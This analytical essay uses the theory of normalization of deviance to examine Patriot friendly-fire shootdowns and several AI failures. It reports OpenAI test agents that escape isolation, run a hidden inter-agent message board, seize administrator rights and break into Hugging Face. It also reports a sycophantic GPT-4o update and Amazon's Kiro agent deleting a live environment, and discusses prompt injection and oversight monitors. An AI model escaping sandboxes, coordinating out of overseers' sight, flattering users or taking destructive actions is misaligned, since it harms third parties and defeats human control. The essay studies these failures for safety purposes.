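Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode, a person has to approve each engagement, while in automatic mode the system can fire unless the crew stops it. John Hawley, a psychologist, first worked with the system in the late 1970s. In a first-hand account published by the Washington think tank CNAS (2017), he describes Patriot as one of the first American weapons that could use lethal force with little direct human oversight.

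The automatic mode was therefore part of the original design. There was a good reason for it, because a crew may have only seconds to respond to an incoming missile. But crews became less able to supervise it. An Army briefing, described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), said it was critical for crews to track both friendly and enemy aircraft. It also said that the officers who control Patriot's fire had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied". That period began around the Gulf War of 1991, in which Patriot became famous for firing at Iraqi missiles. In Hawley's explanation, trust in the automation grew while the crews' expertise declined.

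The clearest warning concerned the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from hostile ones. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. As quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the panel called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that the problem had never received enough support for "a robust fix". In 2003, a Senate committee had also complained of "longstanding" trouble with combat identification.

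On March 23, 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 south of Najaf. The pilot fired first and disabled the battery without injuring any soldiers, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. On April 2, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The first two events were serious warnings, but there was little time to retrain anybody before the third.

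The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that crews should have a greater role in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews. It also blamed poor identification systems and the inability to combine Patriot's data with data from other battlefield sensors. As in the Black Hawk shootdown, pilots and the people watching the radar depended on an identification system that did not work as planned. Yet the panel called Patriot a "substantial success" because it appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. Both judgements can be right, because coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties during the invasion, which gave a system tuned for a handful of missiles many chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy.

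Patriot is a better candidate for normalization of deviance than Uber, but the public evidence is incomplete. The Army briefing implies a standard for keeping track of aircraft but doesn't show that crews had previously met it. The neglect lasted for years without visible harm, mainly because crews rarely faced many friendly aircraft and incoming missiles at the same time. The lack of visible harm was therefore weak evidence that the crews and the identification equipment were good enough.

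The fourth condition is the hardest to judge. The Defense Science Board's puzzlement suggests that people knew about the identification problem and left it unsolved. They may have come to accept the risk, as NASA's engineers did with O-ring erosion, or they may have still considered it a serious fault but never received enough money to fix it. Only the first would be normalization of deviance, and determining which happened would require the Army's internal risk reviews from the 1990s. The loss of skill is simpler to explain, since the Army trained its crews for the threat it expected.

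### The strike on a school in Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, has raised similar questions about AI-assisted targeting. On the first day, a strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, a military system made by the software company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

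The cause of the strike is disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

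A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that rate alone doesn't show how much time anyone spent on the school. Many people can check targets at the same time, and planners may have approved some of them long before the war.

Even if the officials' criticisms are correct, they describe errors in one strike. Outdated intelligence can cause a disaster in an organization whose checks have not changed for years. The strike also came on the first day of the war, before crews could have relaxed during a quiet period, so any drift must have happened earlier, in exercises or previous campaigns. To establish that drift occurred, investigators would need to know how recent the intelligence on a target had to be, who had to confirm it, and whether staff had gradually begun to skip those steps without visible harm.

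## Which warnings were tolerated before recent chatbot and AI agent failures?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on its own computers got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had seen related behaviour in May and June, and the tests had continued. OpenAI later published dates for much of what its staff saw and did, so we can ask whether people had come to accept a warning sign or missed it for some other reason.

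Normalization of deviance is only one way to end up ignoring a warning. Each explanation should leave different traces:

- If people gradually redefined the standard, their later decisions should cite earlier ones as precedents, as Thiokol's briefing on O-ring erosion did in 1985.
- If information failed to travel, the people who made the decision should turn out not to have known about the earlier cases.
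- If the decision was hurried, they should have known about the danger and gone ahead because of a deadline.
- If no standard existed, staff should have had no rule to apply, and the organization will probably have written one afterwards.

More than one of these can be true of the same failure.

### Nine weeks of testing at OpenAI

The Hugging Face incident happened during weeks of internal testing, not after a long public deployment, so it is limited evidence of how an organization behaves after years without an accident. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI began testing the research model on May 7. The agents broke into Hugging Face about nine weeks later. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, but the research model, which OpenAI had never intended to release, did most of the damage.

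Many of the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. In its August technical report on the incident, OpenAI explains that it ran such tests with some safeguards switched off to show the models' full abilities. It relied on isolation instead, and many of the agents were supposed to have no internet access or contact with one another.

The first warning came on May 8, when an agent in a training run tried to get internet access and failed. On May 12 an agent left a note for other agents in a shared file store, which gradually became what OpenAI calls a message board. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the board and found instances of unauthorized internet access. OpenAI doesn't name the team or describe any action that followed.

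On June 27 a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the file store as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents kept using the store so heavily that it crashed late on July 4. The next day, responders discovered that somebody had gained administrator control of it, and OpenAI opened a security incident. The company took the store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and built a replacement store. It also blocked the route to administrator control and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. By July 8, agents were on the internet again and had started a new message board.

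OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data had been affected. Another security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and on July 20 it found evidence linking them to the attack. It then stopped the tests and told Hugging Face, and it made its involvement public on July 21. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI had gone about a week without knowing what its agents had done.

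### What the leaders of the July response did not know

At OpenAI, one team noticed the message board in late May, and the responders who handled the June alert had also come across it by July 5. Yet OpenAI writes that neither the board's existence nor the significance of the agents' communication was "apparent" at the time to the leaders responsible for incident detection and response.

The wording doesn't make clear what went wrong. Perhaps nobody told them about the board, or perhaps someone mentioned it in a message they had no reason to think was important. Either would fit Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy. In a similar diagnosis, OpenAI found that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security problems, and that recognizing it can take several specialist teams. A researcher might see an agent leaving notes for other agents as a curiosity, while a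 security engineer would be more interested in the stolen administrator rights.

This affected what the July responders fixed. They treated the incident as a break-in through a software flaw, so they fixed the flaw and removed the agents' shared credentials. Rebuilding the store also wiped the message board as a side effect. These measures made sense if the flaw was the problem. But agents had been getting around restrictions since May, and a team that knew this would have had good reason to expect them to look for another way out. NASA's 1985 review of the damaged nozzle joint had a similar weakness, because NASA blamed the leak test and left the wider erosion problem unresolved.

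The responders had some grounds for confidence, because three attempts to reach outside addresses through the store failed on July 6, after the rebuild. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone was watching those attempts or took them as proof that the fix worked. The failures were weak evidence, since the agents could try many other methods.

Even if the leaders had known about the May finding, they might still have decided to restart, because they could have judged that the rebuild dealt with it. OpenAI is slightly inconsistent about how much the earlier signs should have counted. Its technical report concludes that some of them "could have" triggered an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says "should have".

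### Letting the run continue

The June 27 decision looks more like normalization of deviance, because the responders had identified the odd behaviour and let it continue. OpenAI hasn't published the responders' reasons. One plausible explanation is that ExploitGym is a hacking test, so they took an alert about hacking as a sign that the test was working. But the agents were supposed to attack the software in the test, and the alert concerned OpenAI's own network.

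That would be an understandable mistake for on-call staff, who have to decide quickly and mostly deal with false alarms and ordinary faults. Investigators would need the alerts from earlier hacking tests to show that it was also the result of drift. The June 27 mistake would be part of a drift if staff used to stop a run when agents scanned the internal network and gradually stopped doing so because nothing bad happened, whereas it was a single misjudgement if this was the first such alert.

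OpenAI's later changes suggest that staff also had little guidance. The company already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, but it is now adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour. The protocol will specify which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. The possible triggers include unauthorized communication between agents. OpenAI calls these "clearer rules", so some rules may have existed before, but they evidently didn't make clear what to do about a message board.

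Under a new rule, responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. In June, by contrast, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Lund described the burden of proof as likewise reversed on the eve of the *Challenger* launch, when Thiokol had to prove that it wasn't ready. The June alert was not a false positive, so the new rule would have required staff to pause the run if OpenAI classed the alert among the most severe.

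### Warnings that reached the executives

At least one warning reached OpenAI's top executives. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported in late September that two employees had emailed them months before the incident, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, either to learn how advanced they were or to keep them secure. Executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The Times had seen the messages.

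The anonymous employees said OpenAI took no extra security measures as a result. According to a Chinese account of the Times report, 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), they also said staff had made similar complaints for months, which the company ignored or acted on too slowly. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company is committed to security, takes every report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. He said it was improving its practices as models became more capable, recognized that it had to move faster, and had slowed some of its AI development.

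That reply does not dispute the emails. If the Times described them accurately, they are direct evidence of production pressure, and structural secrecy can't explain why executives failed to act on a concern they had received and answered. Their answer was about the release schedule and gave no sign that they had come to consider the existing monitoring good enough, so their decision is closer to a calculated risk than to normalization of deviance.

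But the emails were about monitoring in general. They don't show that any executive knew about the message board, or that the schedule influenced the decisions of June 27 and July 7. The model that caused most of the damage had no release date, although GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, was in the same tests.

Outside researchers told the Times about similar experiences. In July the security firm Hacktron reported a way into OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, criticized how far the researchers had gone. He later apologized, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September a report from the Objective-See Foundation about exposed ChatGPT conversations stalled until one of the foundation's analysts directly contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. Many companies are slow to handle such reports, so these two cases add only a little support to the employees'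 account.

How an organization treats people who raise concerns can affect whether later warnings are passed on. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), three people whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October allege that it punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says that they mishandled sensitive information. The dismissals came after the incident, so they can't help explain it, whoever is right.

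### A check that was never there

Many of OpenAI's models reason in text before they act, and the company used automated monitors to check this text for signs of misbehaviour. The monitors covered many of its largest training runs and most of its internal coding agents. They did not run on the tests in this incident, where they might have caught the agents.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because during the investigation the company improved its monitors' ability to spot these particular behaviours. A retrospective search also found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

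OpenAI's account does not suggest that it once monitored these tests and then stopped. Monitoring seems to have been missing from the start, as emergency braking was on Uber's test cars. This may have mattered less with earlier models, which may have been too weak to get out of the isolated test environment. OpenAI says that it designed the isolation around its understanding of the threat at the time.

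### Which explanation fits OpenAI best

The case easily meets the first three conditions of the four-part test for normalization of deviance, at least up to early July. OpenAI had set a standard by forbidding internet access in these environments. Agents repeatedly departed from it, and no harm was visible until the crash on July 4.

The harm may have gone unnoticed mainly because nobody was looking for it. CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reported in September that agents had hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and searched the site for weaknesses as early as May. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that agents used exposed account credentials that month, but it found no evidence connecting this to the attack that Hugging Face disclosed in July.

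The case falls short of the fourth condition, a changed judgement of what is acceptable. People can treat earlier deviations as a precedent only if they know about them. NASA's reviewers knew the history of O-ring erosion and cited it, whereas the leaders of the July 5 response apparently didn't know about the finding from May. They also took the break-in seriously once they saw it.

The evidence therefore best supports the explanation that information was not passed on, and the lack of clear rules for responding to this kind of behaviour made the problem worse. Production pressure probably contributed to the weak monitoring, though its effect on the decisions in June and July is unknown. Normalization of deviance could also have played a part if the on-call staff had grown used to strange behaviour in hacking tests, but nobody has published the records that would show whether this happened.

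This conclusion depends heavily on OpenAI's version of events, and saying that leaders did not know is one of the less damaging explanations a company can give. The outside review by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, doesn't help much because, according to Forlini, OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. They did not investigate the warnings in May and June or the July 5 response. More documents may emerge, as *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company and that other states had asked it to preserve its records.

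OpenAI's standards have become stricter since the incident, but its checks have failed again. In September the company disclosed that its latest model had bypassed new safeguards and reached the internet, as 凤凰网 also reported. A review then found earlier cases of unauthorized access that nobody had detected. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and decided not to release one of them, GPT-6.1 Astra, after researchers raised safety concerns. These decisions suggest that the company had not come to regard such access as normal.

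### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had overruled a different kind of warning a year earlier. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the chatbot sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May.

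Before the release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests. It also seemed popular with the small share of users who received it in an A/B test, which compared their reactions with those of users on the old version. But some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than these reports and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

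The testers had not identified the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests that the company used to approve a release measured it. The update also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this may have weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check, since people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. The A/B test was also a weak check on sycophancy, because a flattering chatbot can please users in the short term.

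The people who approved the release knew about the testers' unease but gave it less weight than the metrics. A vague impression is hard to defend against a favourable number, even when the number measures something else. Boisjoly faced a similar problem when Marshall's managers asked him to quantify the danger of a cold launch and he could not.

OpenAI had already published principles under which its models should not be sycophantic, but it had no release criterion that would block an update for violating them. There is little sign that the company had loosened such a criterion over time. The success of several earlier updates to GPT-4o's personality may have increased its trust in the metrics, but OpenAI doesn't say so, and its account doesn't mention a deadline. The best explanation is the missing criterion, together with poor judgement about which evidence to believe.

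Afterwards, OpenAI committed to treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. That commitment would not have covered the message board a year later, because the agents were still in training and testing and nobody was deciding whether to launch them.

### Amazon's coding tools

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had suffered at least two outages involving its own AI coding tools. In one of them, in mid-December 2025, engineers gave an AI agent called Kiro permission to change a system that customers use to look at their costs. According to people familiar with the matter, the agent decided to delete and recreate the system's environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

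Employees told the newspaper that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave the tools the same permissions. Such a change normally needs a second person's approval, but in these two cases the engineers did not need it. One senior employee called the outages small but "entirely foreseeable".

Amazon denied that AI caused either event. It blamed user error and called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, because any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. The company said that Kiro by default asks for authorization before it acts, but that the engineer in the December case had broader permissions than expected. It also stressed that the December outage affected a single service in part of China and that the other event affected no customer-facing AWS service.

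The denial may be correct, since an engineer with those permissions could have deleted the environment by hand. But most engineers would probably hesitate before deleting a live system, and the second approval is there for when they don't. If an agent inherits an engineer's permissions without anyone checking that they suit an agent, the organization loses some of that protection. The denial therefore doesn't settle whether Amazon had adequate checks on the tool.

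AWS responded by training staff and requiring peer review for access to live systems. In March, after further outages in Amazon's retail business, the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. An internal briefing note had listed contributing factors, including new uses of generative AI that did not yet have fully established good practices and safeguards. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents under review had involved AI tools and that AI-written code had caused none of them.

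If the briefing note was right, the most likely explanation is that no standard existed for this use of agents. Amazon wrote its rule requiring a second approval for people, and introduced AI tools before anyone settled how the rule applied to them. The main alternative is practical drift. Engineers may have collected broader permissions over the years because this saved time and did no harm until an agent used them. Amazon's remark that the permissions were "broader than expected" fits that account well. Its access records would show when the engineer received the permissions, who approved them, and how many colleagues had the same permissions.

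## Does the theory explain AI failures or only describe them afterwards?

None of the real AI cases described so far clearly meets all four conditions for normalization of deviance. At OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July break-in apparently didn't know about the earlier warnings, so they could hardly have grown used to them. Yet several writers think this kind of drift is already well under way in AI. Most of the companies they have in mind have not had a serious accident, so no investigator has collected the records that would show whether these writers are right.

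### The argument from quiet years

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, argued in December 2025 that AI vendors and their customers were normalizing deviance. His argument applies especially to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document and an AI system carries them out when it reads the text. Rehberger pointed out that language models don't consistently follow instructions even without an attacker, yet vendors let the models' output trigger important actions. This usually goes well, so vendors lower their guard or drop human oversight, confusing, in his words, "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

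*The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), recommended the essay and quoted it at length. He had wondered for some time whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused real economic harm. A month later, in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) predicted a "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents within a year. The worst version he could imagine was a worm that spreads by prompt injection and adds itself to the software packages its victims maintain. He said he was careless too, because he gave agents almost full control of his computer and felt reassured each time they did no damage. He repeated the forecast in the spring, according to a podcast summary by StationLM.

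Willison also admitted that every six months he had predicted a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack, and that each time it had failed to arrive. The theory predicts a quiet period of unknown length followed by a disaster, so it fits both another quiet year and a disaster. His failed predictions therefore count little against the theory, which is a weakness in it. The attack on Hugging Face in July made headlines, but OpenAI's account does not describe an outsider tricking the agents. In August, Willison (2026) suspected that the key to what went wrong was that OpenAI was training a new model at the time. That explanation concerns the kind of work OpenAI was doing and doesn't require drift.

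Researchers could test the theory by identifying organizations that have relaxed a particular check and predicting that they will have more failures than similar organizations that have kept it.

### Four mechanisms from three disasters

Barkett and colleagues make a broader case, identifying four mechanisms in earlier disasters: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. Besides *Challenger*, they draw on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019.

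At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open, and operators could not tell the reactor's condition from its confusing instruments. According to the paper, operators had long worked around small anomalies informally without systematically reporting them, so people with the authority to act did not learn of them. Boeing's MCAS software relied on a single sensor and pushed the aircraft's nose down when that sensor failed. Boeing had expanded the software's authority in steps during development, judging each step acceptable. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose managers overruled some of the agency's engineers.

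Barkett and colleagues see the same mechanisms in AI. Competition between developers, and between the United States and China, creates the pressure. Good test scores and uneventful releases provide false assurance. Safety researchers, product teams and executives work with different information and incentives. Developers also write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies, much as Boeing certified its own aircraft. They argue that AI companies are in a worse position than NASA or Boeing, because AI companies face all four problems at once and have little experience to draw on.

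The evidence for structural secrecy is the strongest, since one team at OpenAI knew about the agents' message board in May and the leaders of the July response apparently did not. Erosion of oversight fits less convincingly, because oversight has to exist before it can erode and the paper itself calls AI governance "embryonic".

The historical cases don't all show normalization either. Boeing expanded MCAS before any airline flew the aircraft, so a record of safe passenger flights can't have persuaded its engineers that each expansion was safe. Scholars usually explain Three Mile Island with the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex, tightly connected systems sometimes fail in ways nobody can foresee. Barkett and colleagues consider their reading complementary to Perrow's. But the four mechanisms are organizational weaknesses, and normalization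 of deviance is only one possible result of them.

### Choosing the disasters

All three cases ended in disaster. Barkett and colleagues chose them because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and concede that the cases show how the dynamics work but not how often they end in failure. Organizations that never have an accident also have deadlines, hierarchies and past successes.

Production pressure helps predict accidents only if it is less common among companies that avoid them. As an invented example, suppose that 5 percent of companies running a hazardous technology will have a serious accident, and that 95 percent of the companies that have one are under heavy production pressure. If 90 percent of the other companies are under the same pressure, learning that a company is under pressure raises its estimated chance of an accident from 5 percent to only 5.3 percent. If 30 percent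 of the others are, the estimate rises to 14 percent. Nobody has measured what share of AI developers that avoid serious accidents are under such pressure.

The paper cites a review of 33 studies that found consistent evidence of these dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. This makes it less likely that *Challenger* was an isolated case. But the review covered research that applied the concept of normalization to high-risk industries. Finding these dynamics in every sector also doesn't show that organizations with more of them had more accidents.

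A case study can still establish that a process exists. Doctors learn how a disease develops by studying people who have it, though they also need to study healthy people to work out who is at risk. The documents Vaughan studied show that engineers used one accepted risk to justify accepting the next, so the decisions were linked by more than timing.

Hindsight is a related difficulty. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how a historical episode ended tend to think that ending was more likely all along. After an accident, an ordinary compromise can look like an obvious warning. Vaughan tried to avoid this by reconstructing what NASA's engineers knew at each point, and their decisions are easier to understand once she explains why the signals seemed weak or mixed. But she still knew which part of the shuttle to study because she knew which part had failed.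 Hindsight can also distort judgments of the alert that OpenAI's staff let pass on June 27. Nobody can tell how much it stood out without seeing the other alerts they handled around that time.

Barkett and colleagues accept that the full record exists only after the failure and that "consistency is not proof". They suggest one source that doesn't depend on an accident, the public statements of safety and governance researchers who left AI companies between 2024 and 2026. Several of these statements describe standards eroding as one release after another did no visible harm. They directly address what people inside the companies had come to accept, which is the hardest condition to establish. But people who resign in protest are not a representative sample, so their accounts would be stronger evidence if colleagues who stayed described the same change.

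### A standard to deviate from

AI has no mature standard, which weakens any claim that a company has deviated from one. Barkett and colleagues write that engineers could measure O-ring erosion in fractions of an inch, whereas it is often unclear whether an AI system's behaviour is a worrying anomaly at all. They think this makes the danger greater, but it also makes their claim harder to test.

One reply is to use a standard from computer security, where programmers have long learned not to trust input from strangers. The vendors Rehberger criticizes deviate from that standard. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that many security specialists judged the Hugging Face attack similarly, seeing companies that had failed to take basic precautions, while AI safety researchers mostly saw misaligned models.

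The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan take a middle position. They agree that OpenAI's protections were inadequate and that known methods would have prevented the attack, but they don't expect old security methods to be enough as agents improve. They call for more research on controlling agents, usable tools based on what researchers already know, and organizational standards that get companies to adopt those tools.

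Their explanation describes neglect more than drift, because a company cannot drift away from a precaution it never adopted. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the two argued that people could stay in control of AI without drastic policy interventions. In the later essay, they write that they were "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions".

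The public learned of the agents' behaviour, and reacted fiercely, while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. This is a reason to doubt the more pessimistic versions of drift theory. If this pattern continues, companies will get strong public warnings before a disaster. NASA also had years of warnings, but they circulated mostly among people who had already come to see them as normal.

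In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow objected instead that Vaughan used culture to explain what he would explain by power. Marshall's managers had the power to press a contractor's engineers, and they used it. Perrow's view fits the OpenAI executives who told worried employees that testing had to move fast, because those executives had the authority to decide and didn't need to believe that the risk was small. Of the two accounts, though, only Vaughan's explains why Boisjoly, who opposed the *Challenger* launch, had himself been comfortable with erosion on warmer days.

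### When checking less is right

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel distinguishes "work-as-imagined", what the procedure describes, from "work-as-done". *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014) argues that no procedure fits every situation, so work usually succeeds because people adjust it. The same kinds of adjustment sometimes contribute to a failure. An investigator who finds a gap between rule and practice after an accident would probably have found it when work was going well too, so the gap alone is not a warning.

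Snook has a good answer to the objection that the theory only describes failures afterwards, because he predicts that adjustments become dangerous where units rely on each other's old practice. The objection is more troublesome for Dekker. Nearly every organization takes small, approved steps, so drift into failure is hard to distinguish from ordinary change until the failure happens.

Relaxing a check can also make an organization safer. Reviewers who spend their day on harmless output have less attention for the dangerous cases, and a slow process can hurt the people waiting for it. US aviation regulators relaxed a check in a well-documented case. For decades, most two-engine airliners had to stay within an hour's flight of an airport in case one engine failed. The FAA began allowing two hours in 1985 and three in 1988 for aircraft whose engines had a good enough record. For the three-hour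 limit, it wanted no more than about one shutdown per 50,000 engine hours. Airlines also had to meet extra maintenance requirements, and the agency could withdraw its approval if engines became less reliable. Alaska Airlines, by contrast, lengthened its greasing interval because the previous one had caused no known trouble.

Individual programmers now face a similar choice with much less data. In 2025, Willison's "golden rule" for serious software, quoted in *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled*, was that he would not commit any code he could not explain to somebody else. About a year later, in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison (2026) reported that he no longer reviewed every line his agents wrote, even for software other people would use. He was confident that Claude Code could handle simple jobs, such as running a database query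 and returning the results.

Willison defended leaving an agent's code unread by comparing the agent to another team in a large company. An engineer who uses another team's image-resizing service reads the instructions and looks at the code only if something goes wrong. But he noted that an agent, unlike a human team, has no reputation to lose and can't be held accountable for its work. He felt guilty about the unread code, and saw "an element of the normalization of deviance" in trusting a model more each time it turned out to be right.

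His case comes close to meeting all four conditions. He had a written standard, departed from it repeatedly and reported no harm. His judgement had changed only in part, as the guilt shows. He may still have been right to read less, because the agents had improved and he kept his confidence to simple tasks. The four conditions identify a shift in standards but can't show whether it was justified. For that, the organization or person should be able to meet some further conditions before relaxing a check:

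1. Somebody has measured how often the system fails, without relying on the check they plan to relax.
2. The evidence comes from the same model, and from tasks and users like those to come.
3. The people deciding compare the new level of checking with the original standard as well as with the latest exception.
4. The organization can find and repair most of the errors that will now get through, and it keeps the check where it can't.
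5. Everyone who relies on the check knows about the change.
6. The decision specifies a result that would bring the check back.

The second condition can fail in the middle of a job. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, thinks a long-running AI task can create new risks as it proceeds (Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*). He thinks people should reassess the model's abilities and tools after each change, and decide again whether to let it continue.

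The FAA's decision meets these conditions fairly well. Willison's partly meets the second, but he mentions no measured error rate and no result that would make him start reading again. The claims manager in the invented example had a sample of checked claims but never told the fraud department about the auto-approval. Whether a relaxation meets these conditions does not determine whether it ends in an accident, but people can apply them on the day of the decision, while a diagnosis made after an accident comes too late for that.

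### Safety frameworks: evidence or rivals?

Barkett and colleagues propose another test that doesn't require an accident. AI developers publish and periodically revise safety frameworks, which commit them to certain safeguards once their models reach certain capabilities. If a developer is learning, its revisions should follow new safety information and tighten or refine the thresholds. If it is normalizing deviance, its revisions should follow competitors' moves, loosen the framework and give more space to clauses about rivals.

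The paper doesn't carry out the test, but we can attempt a rough version using the published changes, drawn mainly from Anthropic's (2026) dated list of updates, OpenAI's announcements and press reports.

| Date | Change | Direction | Developer's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic lengthens the interval between evaluations from three months to six | Looser | To avoid rushed, lower-quality tests |
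| March 2025 | Anthropic adds a weapons threshold and splits its threshold for AI research in two | Stricter | To clarify which capabilities need stronger safeguards |
| April 2025 | OpenAI permits release of "high risk" models with safeguards and adds a clause about rivals | Mostly looser | Sharper focus and clearer guidance |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes more insiders from the threats its security standard must cover | Looser | None given in the list, which calls the change minor |
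| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its unilateral promise to keep risk acceptable but adds risk reports and outside review | Mixed | One developer can't control the total risk |
| April 2026 | Anthropic lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stricter | None given in the list |
| August 2026 | OpenAI expands monitoring and begins to rewrite its framework | Stricter | The Hugging Face attack and a new model's hacking ability |

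The direction of each change is partly a matter of judgement, and minor revisions are missing, but neither pattern clearly dominates. Two of the seven changes refer to competitors, and the August 2026 change is the clearest response to a safety event.

The October 2024 revision looks most like the shuttle reviews, because Anthropic loosened a standard after missing it. It had finished a round of evaluations three days late under its three-month rule, judged that the delay posed minimal risk, and then doubled the interval. But it also disclosed the lapse, along with three others, and its reason for the change may have been sound, since hurried tests can underestimate what a model can do. To judge the change, one would have to compare the gain in test quality with how much more capable the models could become in the extra three months.

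The timing of the May 2025 change is harder to defend. The old wording excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the security standard, and the new wording also excluded sophisticated insiders without state backing. Anthropic made the change eight days before it first applied the standard, with the release of Claude Opus 4. This suggests the company adjusted the standard to what it could achieve by the release date, although it may have just noticed late that the original wording was unrealistic.

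OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework refers to competitors directly. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium risk", but would now release high-risk models with suitable safeguards and consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar. The Decoder described the clause more narrowly, as permission to adjust requirements as long as overall risk did not increase. It also mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) presents the update as setting stronger requirements for reducing risk. Part of the apparent loosening comes from a change in how risk is measured, because the old limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards.

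The largest change is Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had originally promised to pause if it could not implement adequate safeguards in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others moved ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen".

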